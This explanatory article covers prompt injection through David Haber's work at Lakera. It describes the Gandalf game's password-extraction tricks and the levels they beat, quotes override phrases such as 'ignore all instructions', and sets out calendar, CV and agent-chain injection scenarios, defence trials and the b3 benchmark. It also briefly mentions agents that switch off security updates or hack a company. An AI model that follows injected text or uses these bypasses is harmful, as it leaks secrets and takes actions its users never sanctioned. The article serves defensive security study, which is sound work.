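# David Haber of Lakera on prompt injection and securing LLM applications

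## David Haber's career and his account of prompt injection

David Haber is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who works on the security of products built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He holds an MEng in computer science from Imperial College London and founded Cognitir, which teaches AI to large companies and universities, according to Swisspreneur, a podcast about Swiss start-ups. Before he turned to language models, he worked on AI for health care and aircraft. The Org's profile page, *David Haber*, lists leadership roles at Soma Analytics and at Daedalean, an autonomous-flight company.

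Haber founded Lakera in Zurich in 2021 with Mateo Rojas-Carulla and Matthias Kraft. Lakera sold software that screens an LLM's inputs and outputs, and it ran Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a model to reveal a password. The security company Check Point agreed to buy Lakera in September 2025, and a March 2026 Check Point press release lists Haber as vice-president for AI security.

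Many of Haber's public arguments concern prompt injection, a weakness in which text makes an LLM depart from its developer's instructions. He explained his view at length in 2023, when Guy Podjarny interviewed him for the podcast The Secure Developer. The software-security company Snyk published the episode as *AI Safety, Security, And Play With David Haber*.

### Instructions and data in one stream

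An LLM continues text. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

A company that builds an LLM application usually takes a finished model and writes standing instructions for it in ordinary language, called the system prompt. The application's software places the system prompt ahead of whatever the user types, and often adds other text, such as search results, a passage from the company handbook or the morning's emails. The model receives all of this as one sequence. The developer can insert labels to show where each part starts, but the labels are also just text in that sequence.

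In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruitment tool. The developer instructs the model to score each CV against the job requirements, but one candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The developer thinks of the instruction as a command and the CV as data, but the model has no such distinction. It continues a single run of tokens, and a sentence phrased as an order can affect the continuation from anywhere in that run. Developers can train a model to give more weight to the system prompt, or mark outside text as data. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but they add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

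*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025), a Lakera paper co-authored by Haber, Kraft and Rojas-Carulla, divides such an attack into a payload and a trigger. The payload is what the attacker wants done, and the trigger is whatever makes the model more likely to do it, such as the phrase "ignore all instructions", a role-playing story or a message in cipher. In the recruitment case, the payload is the approval of a candidate, which isn't harmful in itself, so a check only for dangerous content would let it through.

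### What to compare it with

Security engineers tend to approach prompt injection through a much older flaw, SQL injection. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A carelessly written web page builds its query by pasting the visitor's text between two quotation marks. If the visitor types a quotation mark, it ends the quoted text early, and the database runs the rest as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program fixes the command in advance, with a blank in it, and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value of the blank, so the database will not run the text, whatever it contains.

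Haber thinks the comparison with SQL injection is inaccurate. He told Podjarny that people don't converse in SQL, whereas they can address an LLM in any human language, or in an encoding that the model can decode. SQL has a grammar, so an engineer can say exactly which characters are dangerous and where. Podjarny added that a defender of an LLM has no quotation marks to look for and no parameterised interface to use. Haber then contrasted the structure of SQL, which a machine interprets and executes, with the very loose structure of a conversation.

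He also called prompt injection "a bit of an unfortunate name" but didn't finish the thought. Podjarny suggested that the name is unfortunate because the attacker has no structure to inject anything into. Pfister and colleagues object to the term because some writers use it only for attacks hidden in outside material. They use "prompt attack" to cover both those attacks and the ones a user types directly.

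Instead of SQL, Haber compared prompt injection to arbitrary code execution and phishing. Arbitrary code execution is a flaw that lets an outsider run any program on someone else's machine. In his view, an attacker who gets instructions into an LLM can likewise make it "execute completely arbitrary behaviour". Phishing uses deceptive emails to persuade employees to hand over passwords. Haber attributed the main difficulty to the human element, because the messages are persuasive language, people, like LLMs, are fallible when they read them, and the possible wordings are endless.

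Two years later, the paper Haber co-authored says that prompt attacks work "similar to SQL injection attacks". The contradiction is smaller than it looks. Pfister and colleagues use SQL to explain why the attack is possible: a system takes in commands and data together, and an attacker hides commands in the data. The comparison is right about this cause, and David C agrees that on first impression prompt injection looks like another instance of it. But the comparison misleads about the cure, because an engineer who has spent years closing SQL holes will expect an equivalent of the parameterised query, and there isn't one. David C calls the comparison dangerous for this reason, but he still sees a lesson in the history of SQL injection. It peaked around 2010, by which time SQL had become a core part of many websites and few of them had dealt with the risk. He fears the same will happen with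 AI.

Haber's own comparisons also have limits. Comparing prompt injection to code execution rightly directs attention to what the compromised system can do. In the same conversation, Podjarny made the practical point that running a stranger's code matters much less on a machine with no network access and no sensitive data. But injected code runs the same way each time, while an injected sentence may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and a model with no tools can produce only text. The comparison to phishing captures that uncertainty and explains why a list of forbidden phrases is not a reliable defense, but it reveals little about how much damage an attack can do.

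David C's preferred term combines the two. A "confused deputy" is a program that an attacker tricks into using rights the attacker lacks. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that an LLM is "inherently confusable", so they can reduce the risk and limit the damage but should not expect to fix it. This is very close to Haber's 2023 position, and David C's term describes that position better than either of the terms Haber chose.

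### An attack by calendar invitation

Gandalf's players attack the model directly by typing to it. Haber considers indirect prompt injection more complex and much riskier, and he used a calendar as an example to explain it.

Suppose an employee has an AI assistant that can see and edit their appointments. An attacker sends a meeting invitation with instructions to the assistant in the description. The employee doesn't need to open it. When the employee later asks the assistant what the day looks like, the software adds the calendar entries to the model's input along with the question, so the attacker's text is in the same stream as the developer's. If the model follows the attacker's instructions, it may delete the calendar or, in Haber's second version, send the attacker details of the other appointments. An authorised user triggered the attack with an innocent request, and the attacker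 never had an account on the system. Haber stressed that the victim may struggle to notice anything because the attack is entirely in plain English.

Haber distinguished prompt injection, in which a third party exploits a model already in operation, from data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a developer uses to train a model. Podjarny thought the two were versions of one thing on different time scales, since both feed a system text that changes its behaviour, and Haber conceded that the terms were not yet settled. The difference matters in practice to a company that buys its model, because the company has little control over poisoning during the original training but decides which calendars and inboxes to connect to it.

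### Capability, robustness and integration

Haber sorts the risks of LLMs along three dimensions. Capability is what the model can do on its own. Robustness is how well it keeps to its intended behaviour when someone tries to persuade it to do otherwise. Integration is how deeply a company has connected it to systems that hold sensitive information or take consequential actions. The table applies these dimensions to two imagined products built on the same model: a shop's chatbot that answers questions from a fixed returns policy, and an office assistant with access to email.

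| | Closed chatbot | Assistant with access to mail |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can write fluent text on almost any subject | The same |
| Robustness | Weak, but only the person typing can exploit it | Equally weak, and anyone who can send the user an email can exploit it |
| Integration | None beyond the chat window; a successful attack yields an improper reply | Private messages, contacts, sending and deleting; a successful attack can leak or destroy them |

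The model is no easier to fool in the second product than in the first, but different people can reach it and it has access to different things. Haber mentioned talks with financial institutions that wanted LLMs to execute trades for clients, which would extend the last row to cover money as well as correspondence.

Podjarny questioned whether the first and third dimensions, capability and integration, are really separate, since browsing the web, for example, is both an ability of the model and a connection to the outside. Haber answered that capability concerns the model alone and integration concerns its surroundings, which settles most cases but leaves some unclear. He did not offer a scale for any of the three dimensions. They are useful for helping a buyer see where it can act. A company that rents a model can do little about the model's capability or inner robustness, but it controls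 the level of integration.

Public agencies have since described how often companies set that level carelessly. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the NCSC and agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand, gives the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

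### Safety as behaviour within stated limits

Haber came to security from industries with a settled idea of safety, which he kept. He defines a system as safe if it "behaves or functions correctly and as expected within its operating conditions". For example, an aircraft may fly only at certain altitudes, and doctors may use a medical device only on the kinds of patient its makers tested it on. The engineer has to ensure correct behaviour within those limits but makes no claim about behaviour outside them, where anything that happens is potentially unsafe. The method is attractive because a developer can set narrow limits and then make strong claims about how the system behaves within them.

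Podjarny said the difficulty was that a functional test has a finite list of requirements, while an attacker can enter anything and an LLM can give endless correct responses. Haber replied that it depends on the level at which one looks. He said nobody had a good understanding of the circuits inside these models, though he found Anthropic's attempts to reverse-engineer them fascinating. He preferred to work somewhere between the model and the whole system, asking what input a given application should expect and who is interacting with it.

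That answer is partly right, because restricting a returns-policy chatbot to questions about returns does reduce the problem. But an instrument can measure altitude and show when an aircraft has left its permitted range, and no comparable instrument exists for sentences. The hostile calendar invitation looks like any other calendar invitation, which is the input the developer built the assistant to handle, so the attack stays within the stated limits.

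The same definition leads Haber to predict that, for LLMs, the line between safety and security will blur and eventually vanish. He describes safety as designing a system to do what its application requires, and security as keeping it that way in operation, when third parties are trying to make it do something else. The failure is the same in both cases, as in Podjarny's example of a road sign that an AI system misreads, either by its own error or because somebody has tampered with the image. Haber likes to point out that German, Spanish and French each use a single word for both ideas.

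Official advice has moved in that direction. In a chapter on how agents may misbehave, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners discuss an agent that switches off security updates, without any attacker involved, because its task is to keep a computer running without interruption. The same chapter also discusses prompt injection. In August 2026 the NCSC issued interim advice on AI systems that act with growing autonomy. The measures reported in MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) would help against accidents as well as attacks: limiting the system's access, monitoring it, isolating it from other systems and keeping the ability to shut it down.

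One difference between safety and security will probably remain after the merger. If a fault appears once in a million ordinary requests, an attacker who finds the request that triggers it can still exploit it reliably. Tests of average behaviour can therefore show a good deal about safety in Haber's sense but very little about security.

### From single applications to networks of agents

The mail assistant is already an agent, meaning an LLM application that takes actions through tools. In Lakera's *The Rise of the Internet of Agents*, Haber asks what happens when such agents deal mainly with one another. His Lakera author page dates the essay to 6 December 2024, but a reader's notebook entry created in January 2024 already summarises it (Gianfree Notes, *Internet Of Agents*, 2024), so the argument is probably nearly a year older.

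He expects a closely connected network of AI-to-AI applications, whether or not anyone achieves artificial general intelligence. People would supervise the network as a whole instead of reviewing each output. He expects sceptics to object that trading algorithms have long acted on their own without requiring a new kind of cybersecurity, and he answers that LLMs have changed the situation. In *Securing Gen AI*, a Citi Ventures interview that followed the firm's investment in his company, he named two changes. The first, which he calls a universal interface, is that anybody can now operate a computer in human language, and therefore anybody can attack one. The second, which he calls universal capability, is that the same system can serve customers, make images and write code without special programming.

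The essay's new point is that attacks can spread between agents. When one agent's output is another's input, an attacker who takes over the first can send instructions to the second, and those instructions can spread to more agents faster than a person could intervene. Haber lists what a secure network would need, including containment and traceability, without saying how to build either. In the Citi Ventures conversation, he was a little more specific, saying that each action an agent takes should be treated as a security-critical transaction. If an agent reads an email and then tries to forward it, something outside the agent should evaluate that step in context and allow or block it.

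The joint guidance of May 2026 contains much the same forecast, warning that an attacker who takes over one agent can also reach any agent that trusts it completely. It describes a procurement agent whose outputs other agents have come to trust. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits its permissions, alters contracts and approves payments. These scenarios are invented, so they show that the agencies find the mechanism plausible, not that it is common. Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* (2026) reports a similar prediction from Dave Gerry, chief executive of the security company Bugcrowd, who, like Haber, has a commercial interest in the subject. Networks of interacting agents already exist. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, describe Moltbook, a social network that appeared in January 2026 and admits only AI agents as users.

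Haber makes the bolder claim, in passing, that interconnected agents are "much more likely to cause catastrophic damage" than rogue AI that acts maliciously of its own accord, which is the focus of public debate. He offers no estimate for either, and events since then have not clearly supported his ranking. Gerry was speaking after OpenAI disclosed that its agentic system had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the NCSC's August advice is about agents that carry out unintended or unsanctioned activity. The same agencies are now concerned with both dangers, which fits Haber's ranking less well than it fits his view that safety and security converge.

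### How far independent bodies agree

Lakera had a commercial interest in prompt injection being the central problem, so others' assessments of it matter. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the ten most serious risks to LLM applications. Prompt injection ranked first in the list OWASP (2023) published in the year of Haber's interview, and it has stayed first in both later editions, the latest from August 2026.

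For that latest edition, OWASP compared practitioners' judgement with a large collection of real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that a ranking by incidents alone would have left prompt injection out of the top ten. OWASP explains that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean successes reach a public database. That may well be true, and indirect attacks are hard to notice, which would lower the count further. But the count would also be low if attackers had simply found easier methods, and OWASP's explanation gives no way to tell which is the cause. The practitioners who vote are also not wholly disinterested, since OWASP (2026) names sellers of AI security among its sponsors.

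The incident record gives firmer support to the third dimension of Haber's account, integration, which OWASP calls excessive agency. The term describes an LLM application with more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. This risk rose from sixth place to third on OWASP's list. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, in a comment that OWASP published with the list, said expert opinion and the incident data agree most clearly on this risk. It also overlaps with prompt injection, since a manipulated output can set off an over-privileged agent, and some of the harm recorded as excessive agency may have begun with an injected instruction.

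The NCSC strongly supports Haber's account of the flaw. ThreatDown had reported an earlier warning from the agency under the headline *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*, an analogy Haber rejects. By December 2025, David C had argued in the agency's own publication that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. David C gave the same reason as Haber, that the model has no separate place for text it must not treat as instructions.

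Haber and David C disagree about what a company should do next. Haber's essay treats the network of agents as a future source of prosperity that needs a secure foundation, and he told Citi Ventures that security teams need an external layer to inspect every interaction with an LLM. David C warns that no product will remove the risk, and says that an LLM may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The joint guidance of 2026 goes further and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. For systems that do go ahead, David C recommends that an LLM have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant built on this rule could still summarise the stranger's calendar invitation, but it could not delete an appointment while doing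 so.

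## The Gandalf game and what its attacks showed

Much of what Haber says about how people attack language models comes from Gandalf, the password game that Lakera put online in May 2023. A system prompt gives the model a password and, from the second level on, tells it to keep the password secret. The player sends the model messages and tries to work out the password from its replies. The player enters guesses in a separate box, and a correct guess opens the next level, which has a different and usually stronger defence.

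The player's password guesses also help researchers tell which attacks worked. Anyone who tests a defence with a ready-made list of hostile prompts has to judge this afterwards, and many evaluations only ask whether a prompt looked malicious. In Gandalf, an attack counts as successful when the player enters the correct password. Pfister and colleagues give the example of a player who asks for the password in reverse. The defence looks only for the word spelled forwards, so it lets the reply through, and the player reverses the letters and enters the password. One minor flaw in this method is that Lakera has published some of the original passwords, so a player who copied one would count as a successful attacker.

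About 20 days after the launch, Lakera explained how the seven original levels worked. Each combines a system prompt, a check on the player's message and a check on the model's reply. Level 1 has no defence, and level 2 adds only the instruction to keep the secret. Level 3 blocks any reply that contains the password, so players had the model spell or encode it. Level 4 uses a second language model to decide whether an exchange has leaked the password. It judges one exchange at a time, so players could ask for the first half of the password and then the second. Level 5 refuses messages that contain the words "password" or "secret", which players can avoid by writing in German. Level 6 uses a language model to judge whether the message concerns the password, and Lakera was surprised at how easily people beat it. Level 7 combines the defences of levels 3, 4 and 6. When Lakera published the explanation,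 only 8% of users had reached level 7.

### Who made Gandalf, and how many people played it

Gandalf came out of a hackathon at Lakera, in which a blue team built defences around a model with a secret and a red team attacked them. The notes to the podcast episode that Snyk published call Haber the game's creator, but he said "we built this thing" in the episode, which is the fairer description. He told The Stack, a technology news site, that the game was going to be called Yoda until somebody sent round a meme of Tolkien's wizard. *Gandalf the Red* has 26 authors, including Haber, and the first three, Niklas Pfister, Václav Volhejn and Manuel Knott, share equal credit.

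Counts of the game's reach use different units, so they don't form a single series.

| When | Players | Activity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 days after launch | Over 200,000 | Close to 9 million "interactions" | Lakera |
| Summer 2023 | Over 500,000 | Over 25 million "attacks" | Haber, to Podjarny |
| Mid-2024 | Over 1 million | 200,000 players had finished seven levels | The Stack |
| 2025 | Over 1 million | Over 40 million prompts and password guesses | Pfister and colleagues |

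By late 2025 the quoted total had doubled to 80 million "data points". That term could cover guesses, replies or anything else the game records, so play did not necessarily double. The player count has barely changed, and ITWeb's *Duelling with Gandalf the gatekeeper* (2026) still gives it as one million.

Haber calls Gandalf "the world's largest red team" and used a version of the phrase in the title of a 2024 conference talk, *Advancing AI Security With Insights From The World's Largest AI Red Team*. The game drew a large and varied crowd. He mentioned players from twelve-year-olds to his grandmother, with many from cybersecurity. But a red team normally looks for weaknesses in a system that somebody depends on, whereas Gandalf's players were all trying to get a password that protected nothing. The game was also one of Lakera's main marketing channels, and Haber told The Stack that a large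 part of the company's business came from people who had played it.

Other researchers built *Tensor Trust*, another online game from 2023, whose players wrote more than 126,000 attacks and some 46,000 defences.

### Familiar attacks in endless variants

Gandalf was just over two months old when Haber described its first lessons to Podjarny. The same patterns of attack kept appearing across models and versions of the game, but there were almost as many variations as attacks, which Podjarny called a long tail. Haber's team had sorted the attacks into roughly ten categories, from plain requests to jailbreaks and more inventive approaches. The familiar attacks are easy to filter, and Haber said they turn up within minutes on any real system that goes online. The variants are harder to filter, and he concluded that defence would be a "data-driven game", with a constant supply of fresh attacks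 to learn from.

Pfister and colleagues later used nine categories for their own data:

- direct requests for the password;
- indirect requests, which refer to it by another name;
- messages in a language other than English;
- context override, which tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions;
- requests for partial information, such as a hint or a rhyme;
- persuasion, for example by claiming authority or urgency;
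- obfuscated input, which disguises the player's message;
- obfuscated output, which has the model disguise its reply;
- fiction, in which the model works the secret into a story or poem.

One prompt can belong to several categories. The researchers labelled 100 to 200 examples of each category and trained a simple classifier to sort the rest. Which techniques work depends on the application. Context override did much better against a model that was supposed to summarise the player's text than against an ordinary chatbot, because the attack first has to make the summariser treat the text as an instruction. A chatbot already treats the player's message as a request, so players did better by exploiting unclear cases, such as whether a rhyme counts as revealing a word.

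Players also emailed Lakera to report a bug in which the game rejected passwords that Gandalf had given them. The model had made those passwords up. Haber told the story to illustrate hallucination, but it also shows why it matters that players had to enter the password as a guess, because a person or program reading only the transcript could easily have marked those attacks as successes.

### The randomised trial of 2024

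The public game was a poor way to compare defences, because players met them in a fixed order and only the better players saw the later ones. From 1 October to 7 November 2024, Lakera therefore ran a randomised trial of a modified version, assigning each player to one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) and one of three setups. In the general setup the model was an all-purpose assistant. In the summarisation setup it summarised whatever the player submitted, which imitates an indirect attack. In the topic setup it could talk only about wizards. The trial collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users in 36,286 sessions, where a session is one player's attempt at one level.

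Players started with level A, then played B, the three C levels in random order, and finally D. The table gives the results for GPT-4 in the general setup. The researchers tested how often each defence hindered legitimate users by sending it 1,000 ordinary requests from a public collection of chats and 60 borderline requests that they wrote to resemble attacks, such as questions about ciphers or protecting a password.

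| Level | Defence | Attacker sessions that failed | Ordinary requests refused | Borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 11% | n/a | n/a |
| B | One sentence telling the model to keep the secret | 20% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| C1 | B, plus a filter for certain words | 43% | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| C2 | B, plus a second call to the same model to check for leaks | 39% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| C3 | A long system prompt that describes the likely tricks | 93% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
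| D | C1, C2 and C3 together | 78% | 1.9% | 26.3% |

Pfister and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the types of defence. The long system prompt appeared to do best by a clear margin, but they had put more work into it than into the leak checker. In the general setup, the long prompt also mistakenly contained a second, wrong password for the first three weeks. They believe this made little difference but did not measure the effect.

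The leak checker did worse than they expected. One reason they give is that it ran on the same model as the application, so the same trick could work on both. Haber had made this argument to The Stack in 2024, when he advised companies not to guard one generative model with another.

### Weighing security against usefulness

A defence that blocks everything is perfectly secure and useless. Pfister and colleagues build this trade-off into a threat model called D-SEC, which treats attackers and legitimate users separately and follows each through a whole session, so that an attacker can learn from failed attempts. They measure security, Q, by the attacker failure rate: the share of attacker sessions that end without a successful attack. They measure usefulness, R, by the session completion rate: the share of legitimate sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. The developer then wants the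 highest value of

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer gives to legitimate users.

In an invented example, defence 1 stops 90% of attackers and lets 99% of legitimate sessions through, so its value is 0.90 + 0.09λ. Defence 2 stops 97% of attackers but lets only 80% of legitimate sessions through, so its value is 0.97 − 0.17λ. The two are equal when 0.26λ = 0.07, or λ ≈ 0.27. A developer who sets λ at 0.1 should choose defence 2, by 0.953 to 0.909. At 0.5, defence 1 is better, by 0.945 to 0.885.

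Setting λ requires a judgement, which no experiment can supply, about how harmful it is to refuse a customer compared with letting an attack succeed. The value should differ between a returns-policy chatbot and an assistant that can move money. The formula also treats every successful attack as equally serious, a simplification the researchers acknowledge.

The completion rate doesn't measure how a defensive system prompt changes the answers themselves. When the researchers compared answers to the same harmless requests with and without one, the defended answers were shorter and differed in content, even when the model had refused nothing. With GPT-4 and the long prompt, the median answer was about 85% as long as the undefended one. A shorter answer isn't always worse, but a developer who counted only refusals would see a rate of 0.2% and conclude that the long prompt barely affected usability.

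### Narrow applications and selected players

Narrower applications were harder to break on average. Against GPT-4, players solved 1.73 levels in the general setup, 1.37 in the topic setup and 1.28 in the summarisation setup. The order was the same for the other two models. These results give some support to Haber's preference for narrow operating limits.

Level D's success rates can't be used to rank the setups, although they make the open-ended chatbot look safest. Of the players who reached level D, 2.9% beat it in the general setup, 6.3% in summarisation and 6.4% in topic. But to reach it, players had to beat all three C levels, which 24.4% did in the general setup, 15.7% in topic and 6.3% in summarisation. The harder setups had already eliminated most of the weaker players, so the players who reached level D there were more skilled. This selection also helps to explain how level D can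 have a lower failure rate than C3 in the table above, although it includes the same long prompt.

The level D figures also appear to conflict. A success rate of 2.9% implies that about 97% of players failed, but the failure rates listed by model for that setup are 81%, 100% and 78%. Pfister and colleagues do not explain the difference. It could arise if the success rate is calculated over all players who qualified for level D, including those who never attempted it.

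### Combining defences and ending sessions

To see whether the three C-level defences catch the same attacks, the researchers took the last prompt from each C-level session in the general and topic setups and ran it against all three. They left out prompts that the simple defence at level B had blocked. Only 14.5% of the rest were caught by all three, so each defence was stopping attacks that another let through. The method partly explains the low overlap, because the last prompt in a successful session had usually just beaten one of the three.

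Blocking a prompt when any one of the three defences flags it stopped 87% of these attacks but also refused 38% of the borderline requests. Blocking only when all three flag it stopped 15% of the attacks and refused 1% of the borderline requests. For a developer who sets λ at 0.75, these rules score 0.68 and 0.78. The best rule the researchers found blocks on some combinations of flags and ignores others, and it scores 0.85.

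The researchers' last test used the history of a session. Most attackers fail several times before they succeed, and those failed prompts can reveal the attack. The researchers took successful sessions whose final prompt had got past all three defences and ran every earlier prompt from those sessions through the same defences. If the system had ended a session at the third flag, the combined defences would have stopped 75% of these attacks.

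That is a large gain from a simple rule, but the replay assumes attackers would behave as they did without a limit. An attacker who knew about the rule could send fewer risky prompts or open a new account. The effect on users is also uncertain, because the researchers had no real user sessions and built artificial ones by drawing requests independently. By their formula, someone who sends GPT-4 ten borderline requests at level D, each with a 26.3% chance of a false flag, has about a 51% chance of losing the session. With ordinary requests, at 1.9% each, the chance is below 0.1%. But real requests aren't independent, and a teacher preparing a lesson on ciphers would probably set off the filter repeatedly.

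Pfister and colleagues accept that password extraction is a narrow task and that other applications need their own tests. The three models are now several generations old. A later test on GPT-4o only resubmitted old prompts, without adapting the attacks to the newer model. Lakera also sold defences of the kind the paper recommends. However, the paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and the team published its data and code, so outsiders can check the analysis.

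### Agent Breaker and the b3 benchmark

Lakera's next game, Gandalf: Agent Breaker, launched in 2025 and replaced the password with more realistic targets. Players attack ten mock applications, most of them agents, over five levels. They might plant a court filing that makes a legal assistant leak a protected witness's name, or a travel blog that makes a holiday planner recommend a phishing link. In another application, they tamper with a chatbot's memory until it will discuss only Winnie the Pooh.

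*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) compares the models inside agents using a benchmark called b3, whose attacks came from an earlier closed trial of the game. The co-authors include Rojas-Carulla but not Haber. Two of the co-authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, so this is not purely a vendor's study.

The benchmark depends on what the researchers call a threat snapshot. An agent calls its model repeatedly, and each call contains all the information the model has at that step. A tester can therefore freeze one step, insert an attack where an attacker could place it and score the output, without building the rest of the agent. In the trial, 947 people attacked ten snapshots, with each player facing one of seven models. They produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers tried the successful attacks on all seven models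 and kept the strongest 210.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the chosen attacks scored 0.56 on average, compared with 0.18 for those in the public dataset, so a test built from ordinary attacks would make every model look more secure than it is. The researchers keep the best attacks private, partly to stop developers from training their models to pass the test.

Each model faces 21 attacks in each of the ten situations, at three levels of defence and five times over, for a total of 3,150 runs. The first level has a light system prompt. The second has a stronger one and, where relevant, a larger amount of harmless material around the attack. The third adds a judge that runs on the same model. According to Lakera's *The Enterprise Playbook for Agentic AI Security*, an attack scores zero if the judge flags the reply. The model's vulnerability score is the average over all runs, and lower is better.

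Grok 4 scored best of the 31 models in the October 2025 version, at 0.20. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lead a revised version that covers 34 models. Most models did better when they reasoned before answering, by about 15% on average according to Lakera, but the smallest did not. Larger models were not reliably more secure than smaller ones from the same family. Closed models generally did better than those with public weights, but Bazinska and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven because a closed service may include the provider's own filters.

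They also conclude that security differs from safety, because Gemini 2.5 Pro came thirteenth overall and first on content safety. The distinction is reasonable, but the content-safety ranking is based on one situation, in which players try to make a mental-health chatbot swear.

In Haber's terms, b3 measures robustness and leaves out most of integration. It can show how a model reacts to a poisoned document, but not how likely the agent is to retrieve one or what other software would do with the result. Bazinska and colleagues suggest extending the method to networks of agents by treating each handover as a separate snapshot. In their example, a planted web page corrupts a research agent's report, which then leads a trading agent to buy. They propose the lower of the two scores as a minimum estimate of the risk to the whole system. This is doubtful, because if the first step works 60% of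 the time and the second 50%, and the two are independent, the attack succeeds only 30% of the time. The lower score is the maximum success rate for this route, and the risk from other routes would have to be measured separately.

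## Protection around the model: Lakera Guard, its evidence and its sale

In the 2023 interview that Snyk published, Haber said he didn't count on model providers to fix all of these problems, soon or ever, because correct behaviour depends on the application. He had recently compared chatbots for children's toys with chatbots for sex toys, where a sentence that suits one product would be badly wrong in the other. An invented detail is also an error in some applications and creativity in others. A provider that trained its model too heavily for safety would make it less useful to many customers. Haber therefore expected most progress to come from protection close to each application, which was what Lakera sold. There, the company that knows what the product is for can define what it may do.

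The argument is stronger for some failures than for others. Each customer has to decide whether its chatbot may discuss sex or competitors' products. But hardly anyone wants an assistant to obey a stranger's calendar invitation, so a provider could train its model against that for everyone. Even then, the application matters somewhat, because an agent that handles customers' emails should act on some of the requests in them, and only the company deploying it knows which.

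### Inputs, outputs and access rights

Podjarny compared this kind of protection to managing employees. An employer limits which rooms they can enter and watches which records they open, but doesn't install anything in their brains. Haber accepted the comparison and added that people put too much emphasis on the input. A check on the output can use more information, because it covers both the request and the model's reply. Some problems, such as a leaked salary, are much easier to recognise in the reply than in the question.

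Haber's data-driven defence needs fresh attacks, which would come from games, red teams and customers' systems. He called this process a "data flywheel". By 2024, Lakera was saying that its game Gandalf produced tens of thousands of new attacks every day, according to Goldman's Fortune article *Lakera snags $20 million* (2024). That is a lot of data, but the original game covers only password extraction.

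Some of Haber's advice requires no detector. Podjarny asked whether a company should give a model its personnel records so that staff could ask questions about them. Haber replied that people forget about access rights. A manager may see more than an employee, and the architecture should control which data reaches the model. Podjarny took this to mean that the application should fetch records when someone asks a question, using that person's permissions. This is slower and may cost more, but someone who tricks the model can then get only what they could already look up. Training the model on the records removes this protection, because the information becomes part of the model and any user might extract it. When companies ask Haber about training on internal financial or employee data, he asks whether they have thought about the consequences.

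### One request through Lakera Guard

Lakera Guard is a separate program that an application calls before and after it calls the LLM. According to *Lakera Guard*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, the application sends the program a message or a whole conversation and gets back a verdict of flagged or not flagged. The application can also ask for a breakdown by detector.

Dropbox, the file-storage company, described its own set-up in detail. McMillin, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *How we use Lakera Guard to secure our LLMs*, explain what happens when a user submits a request:

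1. Dropbox's software sends the text to a copy of Lakera Guard on Dropbox's own servers.
2. Lakera Guard returns confidence scores for prompt injection and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules.
3. The Dropbox product decides what to do with those scores. It can block the request or pass it to the model, which may be an outside one such as GPT-4 or one that Dropbox runs itself.
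4. The model's reply goes to Lakera's content-moderation service, which looks for harassing or explicit material. The product can then withhold the reply.

The application makes the final decision, so a product team can set a strict threshold for one feature and a loose one for another. The output check in step 4 is narrower than Haber's advice suggests. If a hidden instruction made the model praise a particular supplier in a summary, the reply would contain nothing offensive, so only the input check could have stopped it.

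Dropbox required a tool it could run on its own infrastructure, so that customers' text never left its network. It also wanted adjustable sensitivity, frequent updates and little delay on long inputs. Many of the products it considered worked well on inputs under 800 tokens but deteriorated above 4,000, a length its customers' requests routinely exceeded. The engineers tested the shortlist with Garak, an open-source program that sends known attacks to a model, and added tests of their own.

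They also tested how much each tool added to the model's own resistance. In their example, a tool that blocks 90% of malicious prompts adds only 5 percentage points if the model already resists 85%. Subtracting 85 from 90 is correct only if the tool blocks every prompt the model would have resisted anyway. If the two fail independently, the tool blocks 90% of the 15% that would have got through, a gain of 13.5 points. A buyer therefore needs to know which attacks the tool and the model each miss, as well as how many.

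McMillin and colleagues report that Lakera Guard had the lowest delay and the highest security coverage of the tools they tested, but they give no detection rates. They found that some false positives arose because Dropbox cleaned user input poorly, a problem its product teams could then fix. Dropbox has invested in Lakera, so its account is good evidence of how a large customer used the product but weaker evidence that it was the best available.

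### The company's figures

When it announced the acquisition, Check Point (2025) said Lakera's platform detects more than 98% of attacks, adds less than 50 milliseconds of delay and wrongly flags fewer than 0.5% of legitimate requests. The announcement doesn't name the test behind these figures. A Lakera product page gives a detection score of 97.7%, a delay below 17 milliseconds and a false-positive rate of 0.16%. The detection score comes from PINT, Lakera's own benchmark of 3,007 English inputs, which include attacks, long documents and harmless text chosen to cause false alarms. Because the inputs are all in English, the score can't support the company's claim to protect more than 100 languages.

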